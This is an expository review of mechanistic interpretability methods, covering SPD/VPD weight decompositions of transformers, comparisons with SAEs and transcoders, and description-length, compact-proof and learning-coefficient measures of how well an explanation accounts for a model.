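Outside researchers have applied SPD to transformers. Christensen and Smith began with their small copying transformer, which has two attention layers with one head each. Researchers already knew how transformers find an earlier copy of the current token and repeat what came after it. In the first layer, the token after the earlier copy receives information about which token came before it. In the second layer, the attention head uses this information to find that token and copy it. Attention heads that copy this way are called induction heads.

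SPD found this circuit, using one subcomponent in each query and key matrix and one in the first layer's value matrix, which carries the information to be moved. The second layer's value matrix needed 11 subcomponents, about five of them on any one sequence, presumably because the copied information has to distinguish 128 possible tokens. With only the needed subcomponents kept, the output diverged from the original by just 0.0001.

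The attention patterns diverged from the original's by only 0.002 in the second layer, but by 0.385 in the first. The decomposition was trained only to reproduce the prediction at the last token, so training probably did little to preserve attention at positions that don't affect that prediction. The mismatch is harmless in a description of the copying behaviour, but it would be a fault in a description of the whole network.

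Christensen and Smith applied SPD to GPT-2 using only two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". SPD marked 96 subcomponents as active. In the first MLP layer (a block of neurons between attention layers), two of them were active only on parts of Bryant's name and one only on "Woods". Suppressing the directions of one athlete's subcomponents in the original weights made the model much less likely to name that athlete's sport correctly and had little effect on the other athlete's. When prompted for the most famous athlete in golf, the model still output Tiger Woods.

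With so little data, a decomposition can easily take a shortcut, such as leaving most of GPT-2's weights unused and adding a few new subcomponents to the last layer that simply output "golf". Christensen and Smith countered this by replacing only a random subset of the layers at a time, so a shortcut in one layer couldn't rely on the other layers being replaced.

They suggest that they may have found where GPT-2 stores these facts, but the evidence for this is weaker. They show that a fact need not be stored in the layer where it is easiest to edit, since GPT-2 could still complete the Bryant sentence after they set that whole layer to zero. Suppressing what the first layer reads from "Bryant" might damage the model's recognition of the name, with the loss of "basketball" as a side effect. The question about golf doesn't rule this out, since it doesn't name the athlete. It would help to know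 whether the edited model still gets other facts about Bryant right.

### A four-layer language model

On a toy network, a researcher can see that a decomposition is wrong even when it reproduces the outputs, as with APD's short columns. But the toy networks consist of separate mechanisms that are rarely used together, because their designers chose tasks of that kind. Success on them shows that a method can find such mechanisms where they exist, but it doesn't show that a language model has them.

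For a language model, researchers have to rely on indirect evidence. They can test whether the needed subcomponents reproduce the model's predictions, whether removing a subcomponent has the expected effect, and whether they can use the decomposition to change the model's behaviour. Bushnaq and colleagues call good reconstruction necessary but not sufficient, and the lookup table in weight space is an example of why it is not sufficient.

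The 67-million-parameter model was trained for the study on the Pile, a large collection of text. Of its 38,912 subcomponents, 9,972 are in use. An average token requires 205 of them, spread unevenly across the four layers, with about 45, 19, 50 and 92 in each.

The next table gives the model's prediction loss under several ways of using the decomposition, always without the leftover component. The last column gives the percentage of training compute the original model had used when it reached that loss.

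| What remains in the model | Loss (nats) | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unneeded subcomponents scaled down at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Every subcomponent multiplied by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
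| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The 82.4% figure comes from using all the subcomponents at once, so it shows only that they nearly add up to the original weights and reveals little about the short description. The count of 205 corresponds to the row with a loss of 2.94. At that loss, the model's uncertainty is roughly equivalent to a choice among 19 equally likely tokens, compared with 15 for the original.

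Even small improvements in loss take a lot of compute late in training, as the compute column shows. The short description omits whatever the model learned in the final 88% of its training, or an equivalent amount of knowledge spread over many subjects. The omitted knowledge may well include the rarer and more complicated mechanisms.

Few other studies report this measure, but Bushnaq and colleagues found one comparison: an SAE with 16 million latents recovered 10% of GPT-4's training compute when it replaced the activations of a single layer. VPD recovers a similar share while replacing every layer. This is encouraging, but GPT-4 is a far larger model, and the same percentage can correspond to very different losses of ability.

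### One attention behaviour in several heads

Attention provides a good test of whether the subcomponents are useful parts, because a behaviour can be spread over several heads. A head decides how much one token attends to an earlier one by computing a score. VPD splits the query and key matrices into rank-one pieces, so the score splits into a sum over pairs of pieces:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{c,c'} (v_c \cdot x_t)\,\big(u_c^\top R_\tau\, u_{c'}\big)\,(v_{c'} \cdot x_s)$$

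The vector $x_t$ is the activation at the attending token, and $x_s$ is the activation at the earlier token. Query piece $c$ reads along $v_c$ and writes $u_c$, and key piece $c'$ does the same with its own vectors. The matrix $R_\tau$ is a rotation that depends on the distance $\tau$ between the two tokens. The middle factor therefore gives how strongly two pieces match at each distance, separately for each head.

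Multiple heads in the model's second attention layer attend to recent tokens, and Bushnaq and colleagues found that one query piece and one key piece account for much of this behaviour across heads. The two pieces match strongly at short distances and weakly or negatively at long ones. One of the layer's six heads places about 60% of its attention on the previous token, so researchers would usually call it the previous-token head and study it alone.

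Removing this query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly. Removing any other query piece in the layer had no visible effect on average attention at these distances. This is fairly strong evidence that the behaviour belongs to the pair rather than to a single head. The heads seem to read somewhat different information from the recent tokens, though the measurements of this are weak.

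The query piece is important on 96.7% of tokens and the key piece on 99.8%. VPD has trouble with circuits in constant use, so each piece may well contain several mechanisms. The query piece also pairs with a second key piece, which is important mainly on punctuation, brackets and line breaks. This pairing directs attention further back in the text. The query piece therefore takes part in at least two behaviours, which researchers can tell apart only by looking at the pairs.

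### Six subcomponents or 150?

Bushnaq and colleagues also traced single predictions through the whole model. For example, after "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. To find which subcomponents this prediction needs, they kept the subcomponents fixed and trained new importances for it.

The search found six needed subcomponents when it tested only whether they were enough by themselves. Four of them carry information from "princess" to "lost" indicating that the subject is female, and two respond to the verb and make a pronoun more likely. The model gives "her" a probability of 0.895 when it runs with only these six. The same six produce "her" after "The lady lost". This explanation is excellent by the usual standards of brevity and accuracy.

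When the prediction also had to withstand random and adversarial masks, the search kept 150 subcomponents. With those 150 protected, four steps of adversarial search lowered the probability of "her" to 0.443. With only the six protected, the probability fell below 0.0005. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the six produce the right word but don't suppress the parts of the model that would predict something else.

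I would not take 150 as the true number, though. The adversarial search here works on a single sentence, so some of the 150 may be needed only to guard against small interferences that the search can combine. Even so, the six clearly give an incomplete account. Their probability of 0.895 is also a reason for doubt, because a faithful account should reproduce the model's 0.586.

Removing just one of the six subcomponents found for the princess sentence, an output subcomponent in the last attention layer, changes the full model's top prediction to "his", so the set does include a real cause of the original prediction. Bushnaq and colleagues also found six subcomponents for "his" after "The prince lost". Running the princess sentence with only the prince subcomponents gives "his", which suggests that the model treats male pronouns as the default unless something in the text contradicts it.

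A second case needed about as many subcomponents. The model predicts the closing bracket in "<u,v>" with a probability of 0.547, and the search kept 158 subcomponents under adversarial masks. Removing two of them from the full model lowered the probability to 0.046. The model then favoured other closing symbols, so it still seemed to represent that something was open, but no longer which kind of bracket it was.

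### Editing the weights by hand

If a subcomponent has the role that researchers assign to it, they should be able to change that role predictably. Bushnaq and colleagues tried to make the model complete every emoticon as a surprised face, so that ":" would be followed by "o". The change has to depend on context, since colons are common outside emoticons.

They found six subcomponents in the third layer that respond to the first character of an emoticon, and chose one of them. They left its reading direction $v_c$ alone and replaced its writing direction $u_c$ with one that raises the score of "o":

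$$W' = W - \left(u_c + \alpha\,\frac{u_o}{\|u_o\|}\right) v_c^\top$$

The vector $u_o$ is the direction the model uses to output "o", and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. The minus sign cancels the negative sign of the subcomponent's value on emoticons. The edit made the model likely to write "o" after the start of an emoticon.

They compared the hand edit with LoRA, a standard method that trains a small low-rank change to the weights. They trained it toward the same goal, making the model predict "o" while leaving other predictions alone. With 947 training examples, LoRA caused fewer unwanted changes in predictions than the hand edit, both near emoticons and elsewhere. With only ten examples, it caused fewer near emoticons but more elsewhere.

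The hand edit may therefore be useful when labelled examples are scarce. Bushnaq and colleagues say they cherry-picked the task because the model had a few subcomponents devoted to emoticons, and used the first editing technique they tried. They didn't compare the edit with a similar one based on a neuron or a transcoder latent, so the experiment doesn't show that decomposing the weights was necessary. The experiment does confirm a prediction about what one subcomponent reads, which is more than one can learn from the texts on which it is active.

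### Larger models

No outside group seems to have repeated the VPD decomposition of a whole language model. In the closest test, Cao and colleagues applied VPD to a single weight matrix in each of three larger models, GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B. They compared it with their own method, which learns activation features and rank-one weight pieces together. Each run used two billion tokens and kept an average of 32 pieces active.

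VPD did badly on the two larger models. When a language model was asked to pick the odd one out among texts that activate a piece of Gemma, it did no better than chance. The pieces were also redundant. The sets of tokens that activated each of two pieces had an average overlap of 0.44, where 1 means identical sets, compared with 0.03 for Cao and colleagues' method.

Cao and colleagues attribute VPD's weaker results to the distance between the matrix and the signal that VPD learns from. VPD evaluates a piece by its effect on the model's final output, and in a deep model that effect has to pass through many later layers. When they added a loss that compares outputs directly at the matrix, VPD improved but still did worse than their method.

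This result raises doubts about scaling but doesn't settle the question, because VPD is sensitive to its settings, the developers of a competing method ran it, and they decomposed one matrix, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues had decomposed a whole model together. The better result also doesn't support the full description-length criterion. Cao and colleagues left out VPD's requirements that the pieces sum to the original weights and withstand independent removal, because adding them had mixed or negative effects.

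Cao and colleagues also tested their method on a case between the toy networks and an unexplored language model. A model should complete a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Earlier researchers had worked out which attention heads do this and what each contributes. Without using that knowledge in training, Cao and colleagues found weight pieces for the main steps, including one that detects the repeated name and others that stop the model from choosing it. The earlier work describes whole heads, so it can confirm the roles of these pieces but not whether they divide the weights correctly.

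## Can one bit count compare features with mechanisms, and does it track understanding?

Researchers who train SAEs and researchers who decompose weights both want short descriptions, but of different things. An SAE description lists the latents that rebuild an activation and their values. A VPD description lists the subcomponents that an input needs. Instead of either of these, Bushnaq and colleagues want a short description of the forward pass, meaning everything the network computes between the text and the prediction. They use the description length of the weights as a stand-in.

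### What a list of weights leaves out

A list of subcomponents can be short even when the subcomponents work together in a complicated way. Suppose two of them feed the same ReLU neuron. If each contributes 1, the neuron's value is 2, which is the sum of what they would produce separately. If one contributes 1 and the other −1, the value is 0, although separately they would produce 1 and 0. The list is the same in both cases, so it takes the same number of bits. But in the second case, we can't get the neuron's value by adding what the two subcomponents would produce separately.

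Bushnaq and colleagues trace a prediction through their model with an attribution graph, which estimates how strongly each subcomponent influences later ones. The graph alone is not enough to compute the prediction, because it gives the strength of each influence but not the function that produces it. A full description would need those functions, and the field has no general measure of how simple they are. A preliminary look at the model's MLP neurons suggests that subcomponents interact there in simpler ways than they might have. Bushnaq and colleagues speculate that their training encourages this, since removing arbitrary combinations of unneeded subcomponents would be hard if many of them interacted.

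So nobody can yet calculate the length that matters most. The two lengths we can calculate are also hard to compare.

### 2,700 bits and 1,405 bits

An average token in the VPD decomposition needs 205 of 9,972 subcomponents. Listing their addresses, as in the SAE formula, takes

$$205 \times \log_2 9{,}972 \approx 205 \times 13.28 \approx 2{,}720 \text{ bits}$$

The SAE for GPT-2 needed 1,405 bits per token. The message describing features and the one describing mechanisms differ in almost every other respect, so this figure does not show that features give a description half as long as mechanisms do.

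| | SAE for GPT-2 | VPD decomposition |
|---|---|---|
| What the message describes | One activation, at one of 12 layers | The weights in use in all 24 matrices of a four-layer model |
| What it contains | Addresses and 7-bit values | Addresses only |
| What the receiver needs | The dictionary | The dictionary and the text |
| Accuracy | 93% of the activation's variance | Prediction loss of 2.94 instead of 2.71 |

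The third row shows the most important difference. A receiver can rebuild the activation from the SAE message without seeing the text, but has to run the selected weights on the text to get anything from the VPD message. The two accuracies are also in different units, and converting one into the other requires putting the SAE's reconstruction back into GPT-2 and measuring the loss.

The coverage differs too. Twelve SAEs of the same size and sparsity, one for each layer of GPT-2, would need about 16,900 bits per token. Much of that would be redundant because activations in neighbouring layers are similar, and a better code could remove some of the redundancy.

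The bit count depends on the code, even for a single decomposition. If we don't encode the order of the addresses, the VPD message shrinks to about 1,440 bits and the SAE message to about 1,100, so the ratio falls from 1.9 to 1.3. If the receiver has no dictionary, the sender must transmit the weights of the 205 subcomponents. At 8 bits per number, that takes between 2.5 and 6.3 million bits, depending on how many of the subcomponents belong to the large MLP matrices.

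A fair comparison would use two descriptions of the same network and the same measure of accuracy. No published study seems to have made this comparison with bit counts, but Bushnaq and colleagues came close by counting active parts.

### VPD against transcoders

They used per-layer and cross-layer transcoders, as in their test of feature splitting. They replaced all four MLP blocks at once, either with transcoders or with the subcomponents that VPD marks as needed, and measured how much the prediction loss rose. This makes the accuracy of the two methods comparable, but only for the MLP blocks, not for attention.

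Deciding what to count was harder, so they counted active parts in three ways:

- The simplest count is the number of active latents per transcoder, or of active subcomponents per weight matrix.
- A fairer one is the number of parts that help to produce one MLP block's output. VPD needs parts from two matrices for this, and a cross-layer latent helps with several blocks.
- The last is the total number of weights in the active parts. A per-layer latent reads 768 numbers and writes 768, so it has 1,536 weights. A VPD subcomponent in an MLP matrix has 3,840, as does a cross-layer latent that writes to all four layers.

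VPD raised the loss less for a given number of active parts under all three ways of counting them. None of these counts is a description length, because they leave out the address of each active latent (12 bits in a dictionary of 4,000 latents, 15 in one of 32,000) and its value. Still, VPD's advantage probably doesn't depend on the unit of counting, because it held across very different units.

The comparison depends on how each method is trained. VPD learns from the model's final output, while the transcoders had learned to match each MLP block separately, which puts them at a disadvantage in a test of the final output. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore trained new transcoders on the final output as well. This raises the question of whether a transcoder in a later layer should receive clean activations from the original model or activations that already contain the errors of earlier transcoders.

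| Method | Rise in loss, tested as trained | Rise in loss, tested another way |
|---|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoders trained on clean activations | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5, on activations with errors |
| Per-layer transcoders trained on activations with errors | 0.32 at best | 1.6 to 2.2, on clean activations |
| Per-layer transcoders trained one layer at a time | 0.13 to 0.19, replacing one layer | 0.56 to 0.99, replacing all four |
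| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

VPD no longer outperforms the transcoders when they are tested under their training conditions. With 16 active latents per layer, for example, the transcoders trained on clean activations raise the loss by about 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD. But the same transcoders do very badly when the conditions change. Cross-layer transcoders show the same pattern.

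Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that a transcoder trained on activations with errors learns both the MLP block's function and a correction for the other transcoders' errors. This seems right, and it would make the transcoder's latents a poor guide to the original network, however few of them are active. But VPD's stability is weaker evidence for VPD than it looks, because its training masks random subsets of the matrices, which produces conditions much like those in both tests. Transcoders trained on a mixture of clean and erroneous activations would be a better comparison, but the study doesn't include any.

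The ranking of the methods therefore changes with the accuracy test, even though the network and the counts of active parts stay the same. The description-length rule requires a fixed accuracy, so we have to fix both the size of the permitted error and the conditions under which we measure it.

### Measuring an explanation by the length of a proof

A more general measure would work for any explanation, whether it consists of features, weights or something else. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) suggest using the explanation to prove that the model reaches a certain accuracy, and then measuring the proof. Someone who understands how a model works should be able to skip many of the cases they would otherwise have to check.

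They trained 151 transformers, each with a single attention head and no MLP blocks, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models' average accuracy was 99.92%. The head attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one, and copies the number it attends to.

A proof in this setting consists of a mathematical argument that holds for every model with this architecture and a record of a calculation that uses one model's weights to find a lower bound on its accuracy. The record makes up nearly all of the proof's length, so Gross and colleagues estimate that length by counting arithmetic operations.

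| What the proof uses | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (runs every input) | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% | $2^{30}$ |
| The separate paths through the model | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% | $2^{14}$ |
| Also what the attention head responds to | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% | $2^{13}$ |

The brute-force proof runs the model on all $64^4$ sequences, or about 16.8 million. The proof in the second row separates the attention scores, the copying, and the direct path from the last number to the output. It can then show that the model is right on a sequence if it is right on certain simpler sequences, each with at most three different numbers. The shorter proof also relies on the head paying little attention to small numbers, which lets the proof treat many of them together as one worst case.

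The last column, their measure of how much remains to be understood, gives the number of values someone would still have to look up if the proof's assumptions about the model were correct. For the brute-force proof, this is 64 outputs for each of 16.8 million sequences, or $2^{30}$ values.

Across 102 ways of constructing a proof, the shorter proofs tended to leave fewer dimensions unexplained. This is encouraging but partly built in, because handling many cases together both shortens a proof and reduces the number of dimensions it leaves unexplained. A more informative result comes from the short proofs that replace the matrix of attention scores with a rank-one approximation. Among such proofs of the same length, the guarantee was better for models whose matrix was closer to rank one. In the clearest case, closeness to rank one accounted for about 41% of the variation in the guarantee.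 So at a fixed length, the guarantee partly measured how accurately the explanation described each model.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to assess the accuracy and simplicity of any mechanistic explanation, however it was produced. In principle, one could turn SAE-based and VPD-based explanations of the same behaviour into proofs and see which gives the better guarantee for its length, but nobody seems to have tried this.

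The main obstacle is noise. A proof has to cover the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out, which Gross and colleagues call pessimal ablation. VPD's adversarial masks apply the same idea, but they test only the combinations that VPD's search finds, whereas a proof has to cover all of them. When Gross and colleagues approximated each of the matrices behind the attention scores separately, each error was small, but the worst-case combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed nothing. They suspect that there is often no short reason why such errors don't accumulate. In that case, a correct and useful explanation of a language model might have no short proof.

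They also say that the proofs didn't lead to any qualitatively new insight into the models. They first understood the models through ordinary methods, then used the proofs to check that understanding. So a measure can be useful for checking explanations even if it doesn't help much in finding them.

### Counting the reader's share

Gauderis and colleagues still count bits, but they add a second term for the reader of the explanation. The first term, representation complexity, is the number of bits needed to state the parts of a decomposition and the connections between them. The second, interpretation complexity, is the number of bits needed to relate those parts to concepts the reader already has.

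They calculate the representation complexity of a small classifier that takes 64 input features and scores two animals and two colours. They count 8 bits for each weight and 16 bits for each box or wire in the classifier's diagram.

| Decomposition | Boxes and wires | Weights | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dense box | 3 | 256 | 2,096 |
| Animal and colour parts share a hidden layer | 10 | 208 | 1,824 |
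| Animal and colour parts are separate | 9 | 200 | 1,744 |

Separating the two tasks saves 80 bits compared with sharing a layer, and most people would also find the separate version easier to follow. But the two don't have to go together. If $M'$ is a compressed version of the model $M$, then the total explanation gets no longer only if

$$L_{\text{rep}}(M) - L_{\text{rep}}(M') \;\ge\; L_{\text{int}}(M') - L_{\text{int}}(M)$$

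Gauderis and colleagues' parsimony criterion requires a compression to save at least as many bits as it adds to the work of interpretation. If the separate parts had taken 100 more bits to interpret, the 80-bit saving would not have met the criterion.

The right-hand side is difficult to measure because it depends on the reader, and nobody knows how to count it. They address this by choosing the code so that a representation with a shorter code is never harder to interpret than one with a longer code. Any compression under such a code then meets the criterion. They suggest favouring properties such as sparsity, low dimension and hierarchy.

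This is logically sound, but it assumes much of what we wanted to find out, because choosing such a code requires already knowing what people find easy. The guarantee is only as good as that knowledge, and Gauderis and colleagues note that the code in their own example doesn't qualify. The criterion does make clear that we still need evidence on whether a reduction in bits under a particular code goes with a reduction in human effort.

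Their count also differs from those for SAEs and VPD because it includes each part once, not once for every input that uses it. By this standard, VPD may not compress the network. Its 9,972 subcomponents contain between 15 and 38 million numbers, depending on which matrices they come from, while the matrices contain about 28 million. VPD's descriptions are short only because each input needs few of the subcomponents.

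### The length of a whole network

The theory for the description length of a whole network is better developed. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) take it from singular learning theory in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*. Singular learning theory studies models in which many different weight settings give the same behaviour.

Suppose we let the loss rise by at most $\varepsilon$. The settings of the weights that meet this tolerance fill some volume $V(\varepsilon)$. If the volume is large, a rough description is enough to land inside it, so the number of bits needed is about $-\log_2 V(\varepsilon)$. For small $\varepsilon$, and leaving out a slowly changing factor, the volume shrinks as

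$$V(\varepsilon) \propto \varepsilon^{\lambda}$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient. Each halving of the tolerance adds about $\lambda$ bits. A model with two weights that both matter in the ordinary way has $\lambda = 1$, so tightening the tolerance by a factor of 256 takes 8 more bits. If one of the weights has no effect, $\lambda = 1/2$ and it takes only 4. (Hinton and van Camp's noisy weights saved bits for much the same reason.)

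Urdshals and colleagues prove that this gives a two-part code. When the model can represent the true distribution of the data, some code for $n$ data points is longer than the ideal by about $\lambda \log n$. In the classical theory, the excess is $\frac{d}{2}\log n$ for a model with $d$ weights. For neural networks, $\lambda$ is usually smaller than $d/2$, so they can be much more compressible than you would expect from their number of weights.

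To test the connection, they rounded the weights of the Pythia language models, which have up to 6.9 billion parameters, more and more coarsely until the loss had risen by 0.5. They then compared the precision needed to stay within that limit with estimates of $\lambda$ at many points during training. The relation was nearly linear over a large part of training, with an $R^2$ of 0.98 for the models in their main results, which is impressive agreement between two quite different measurements. But the fit leaves out some checkpoints, nobody knows the true $\lambda$ of a large transformer, and the estimates are sensitive to the settings used. A rise of 0.5 is also a loose tolerance, about twice what VPD's needed subcomponents add to the loss of a much smaller model.

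The learning coefficient $\lambda$ can't settle the comparison between features and mechanisms, because it is a property of the whole network and provides no way to divide it. A smaller $\lambda$ also doesn't mean that a network is easier to understand. In the Pythia models, estimates of $\lambda$ mostly increased during training, so the most compressible versions were those that had learned the least.

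### Does a shorter description mean a clearer one?

One reason for doubt is that the choice of code can change which description is shortest. In the example of Gauderis and colleagues, each weight takes 8 bits, and boxes and wires take 16. A code that used 1 bit per weight and left the rest unchanged would be equally correct, but the single dense box would then take 304 bits and the separate animal and colour parts 344, so the less informative decomposition would have the shorter description.

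Using the length of the shortest program would avoid the choice of code, but no general method can find that length, so any length we calculate is an upper bound. If one method's description is 10% shorter than another's, this may only mean that somebody worked harder on its encoding. A large difference under a code that both sides accepted beforehand is better evidence, at least about length.

More fundamentally, a description with fewer bits isn't always easier for a person to understand. A compressed file is shorter than the book it came from, but nobody can read it. Two latents in a dictionary have addresses of the same length even if one stands for "bird" and the other for a mixture of contexts that has no name. A reader who knows a subject will get through a long description of it faster than a short description of an unfamiliar one. Gauderis and colleagues acknowledge that the usual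 measures of complexity assume a reader with unlimited computing power, which is a poor model of a human. They mention epiplexity, a recent measure designed for observers with limited computation, as a possible replacement.

Ayonrinde and colleagues partly answer this with independent additivity, which they base on the limits of human working memory. On this view, we should first consider only descriptions that people can read piece by piece, and use bits only to choose among those. This rules out compressed files, but it doesn't help with the nameless mixture, because independent additivity concerns how the pieces combine, not how hard each piece is to understand.

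They also hope that description length could reduce the need for human ratings of latents, which are slow and expensive to collect. This would work only if description length predicted the ratings. Their evidence, the pen strokes in handwritten digits, is suggestive but doesn't test whether it does.

Bushnaq and colleagues came closest to running such a test on a language model, using a method called intruder detection. They showed a language model several texts that activate a latent or subcomponent and one that doesn't, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. The task should be easier when the activating texts have something obvious in common.

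VPD's subcomponents scored much better when a text counted as activating a subcomponent only if the subcomponent's causal importance there was above 0.1. This filter seems reasonable, since dropping the smaller importances hardly changes the model's predictions. With it, the subcomponents scored about as well as transcoders trained to match each MLP block, and better than transcoders trained on the final output.

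Together with the accuracy results, these scores suggest that using fewer active parts for a given accuracy doesn't necessarily make the parts more coherent. The transcoders trained on the final output could beat VPD on accuracy under the conditions they trained for, but they scored worse than VPD here. The transcoders trained to match each block scored about as well as VPD, even though they had needed more active latents for the same accuracy.

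The transcoders trained on the final output were accurate only under favourable conditions. If we also require accuracy under changed conditions, that rules them out, and VPD does well on both measures. This suggests that bit counts follow clarity more closely when the accuracy requirement is strict. But this evidence comes from one small model, and in Cao and colleagues' similar test on Gemma-2-2B, VPD's pieces scored no better than chance.

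Intruder detection is also a limited measure of understanding. An automated judge or a person can see that texts belong together without knowing what the network does with them. VPD's query piece for recent tokens is important on nearly every token, so the texts that activate it have almost nothing in common. Researchers worked out its role from the weights and ablations, which the judge doesn't see.
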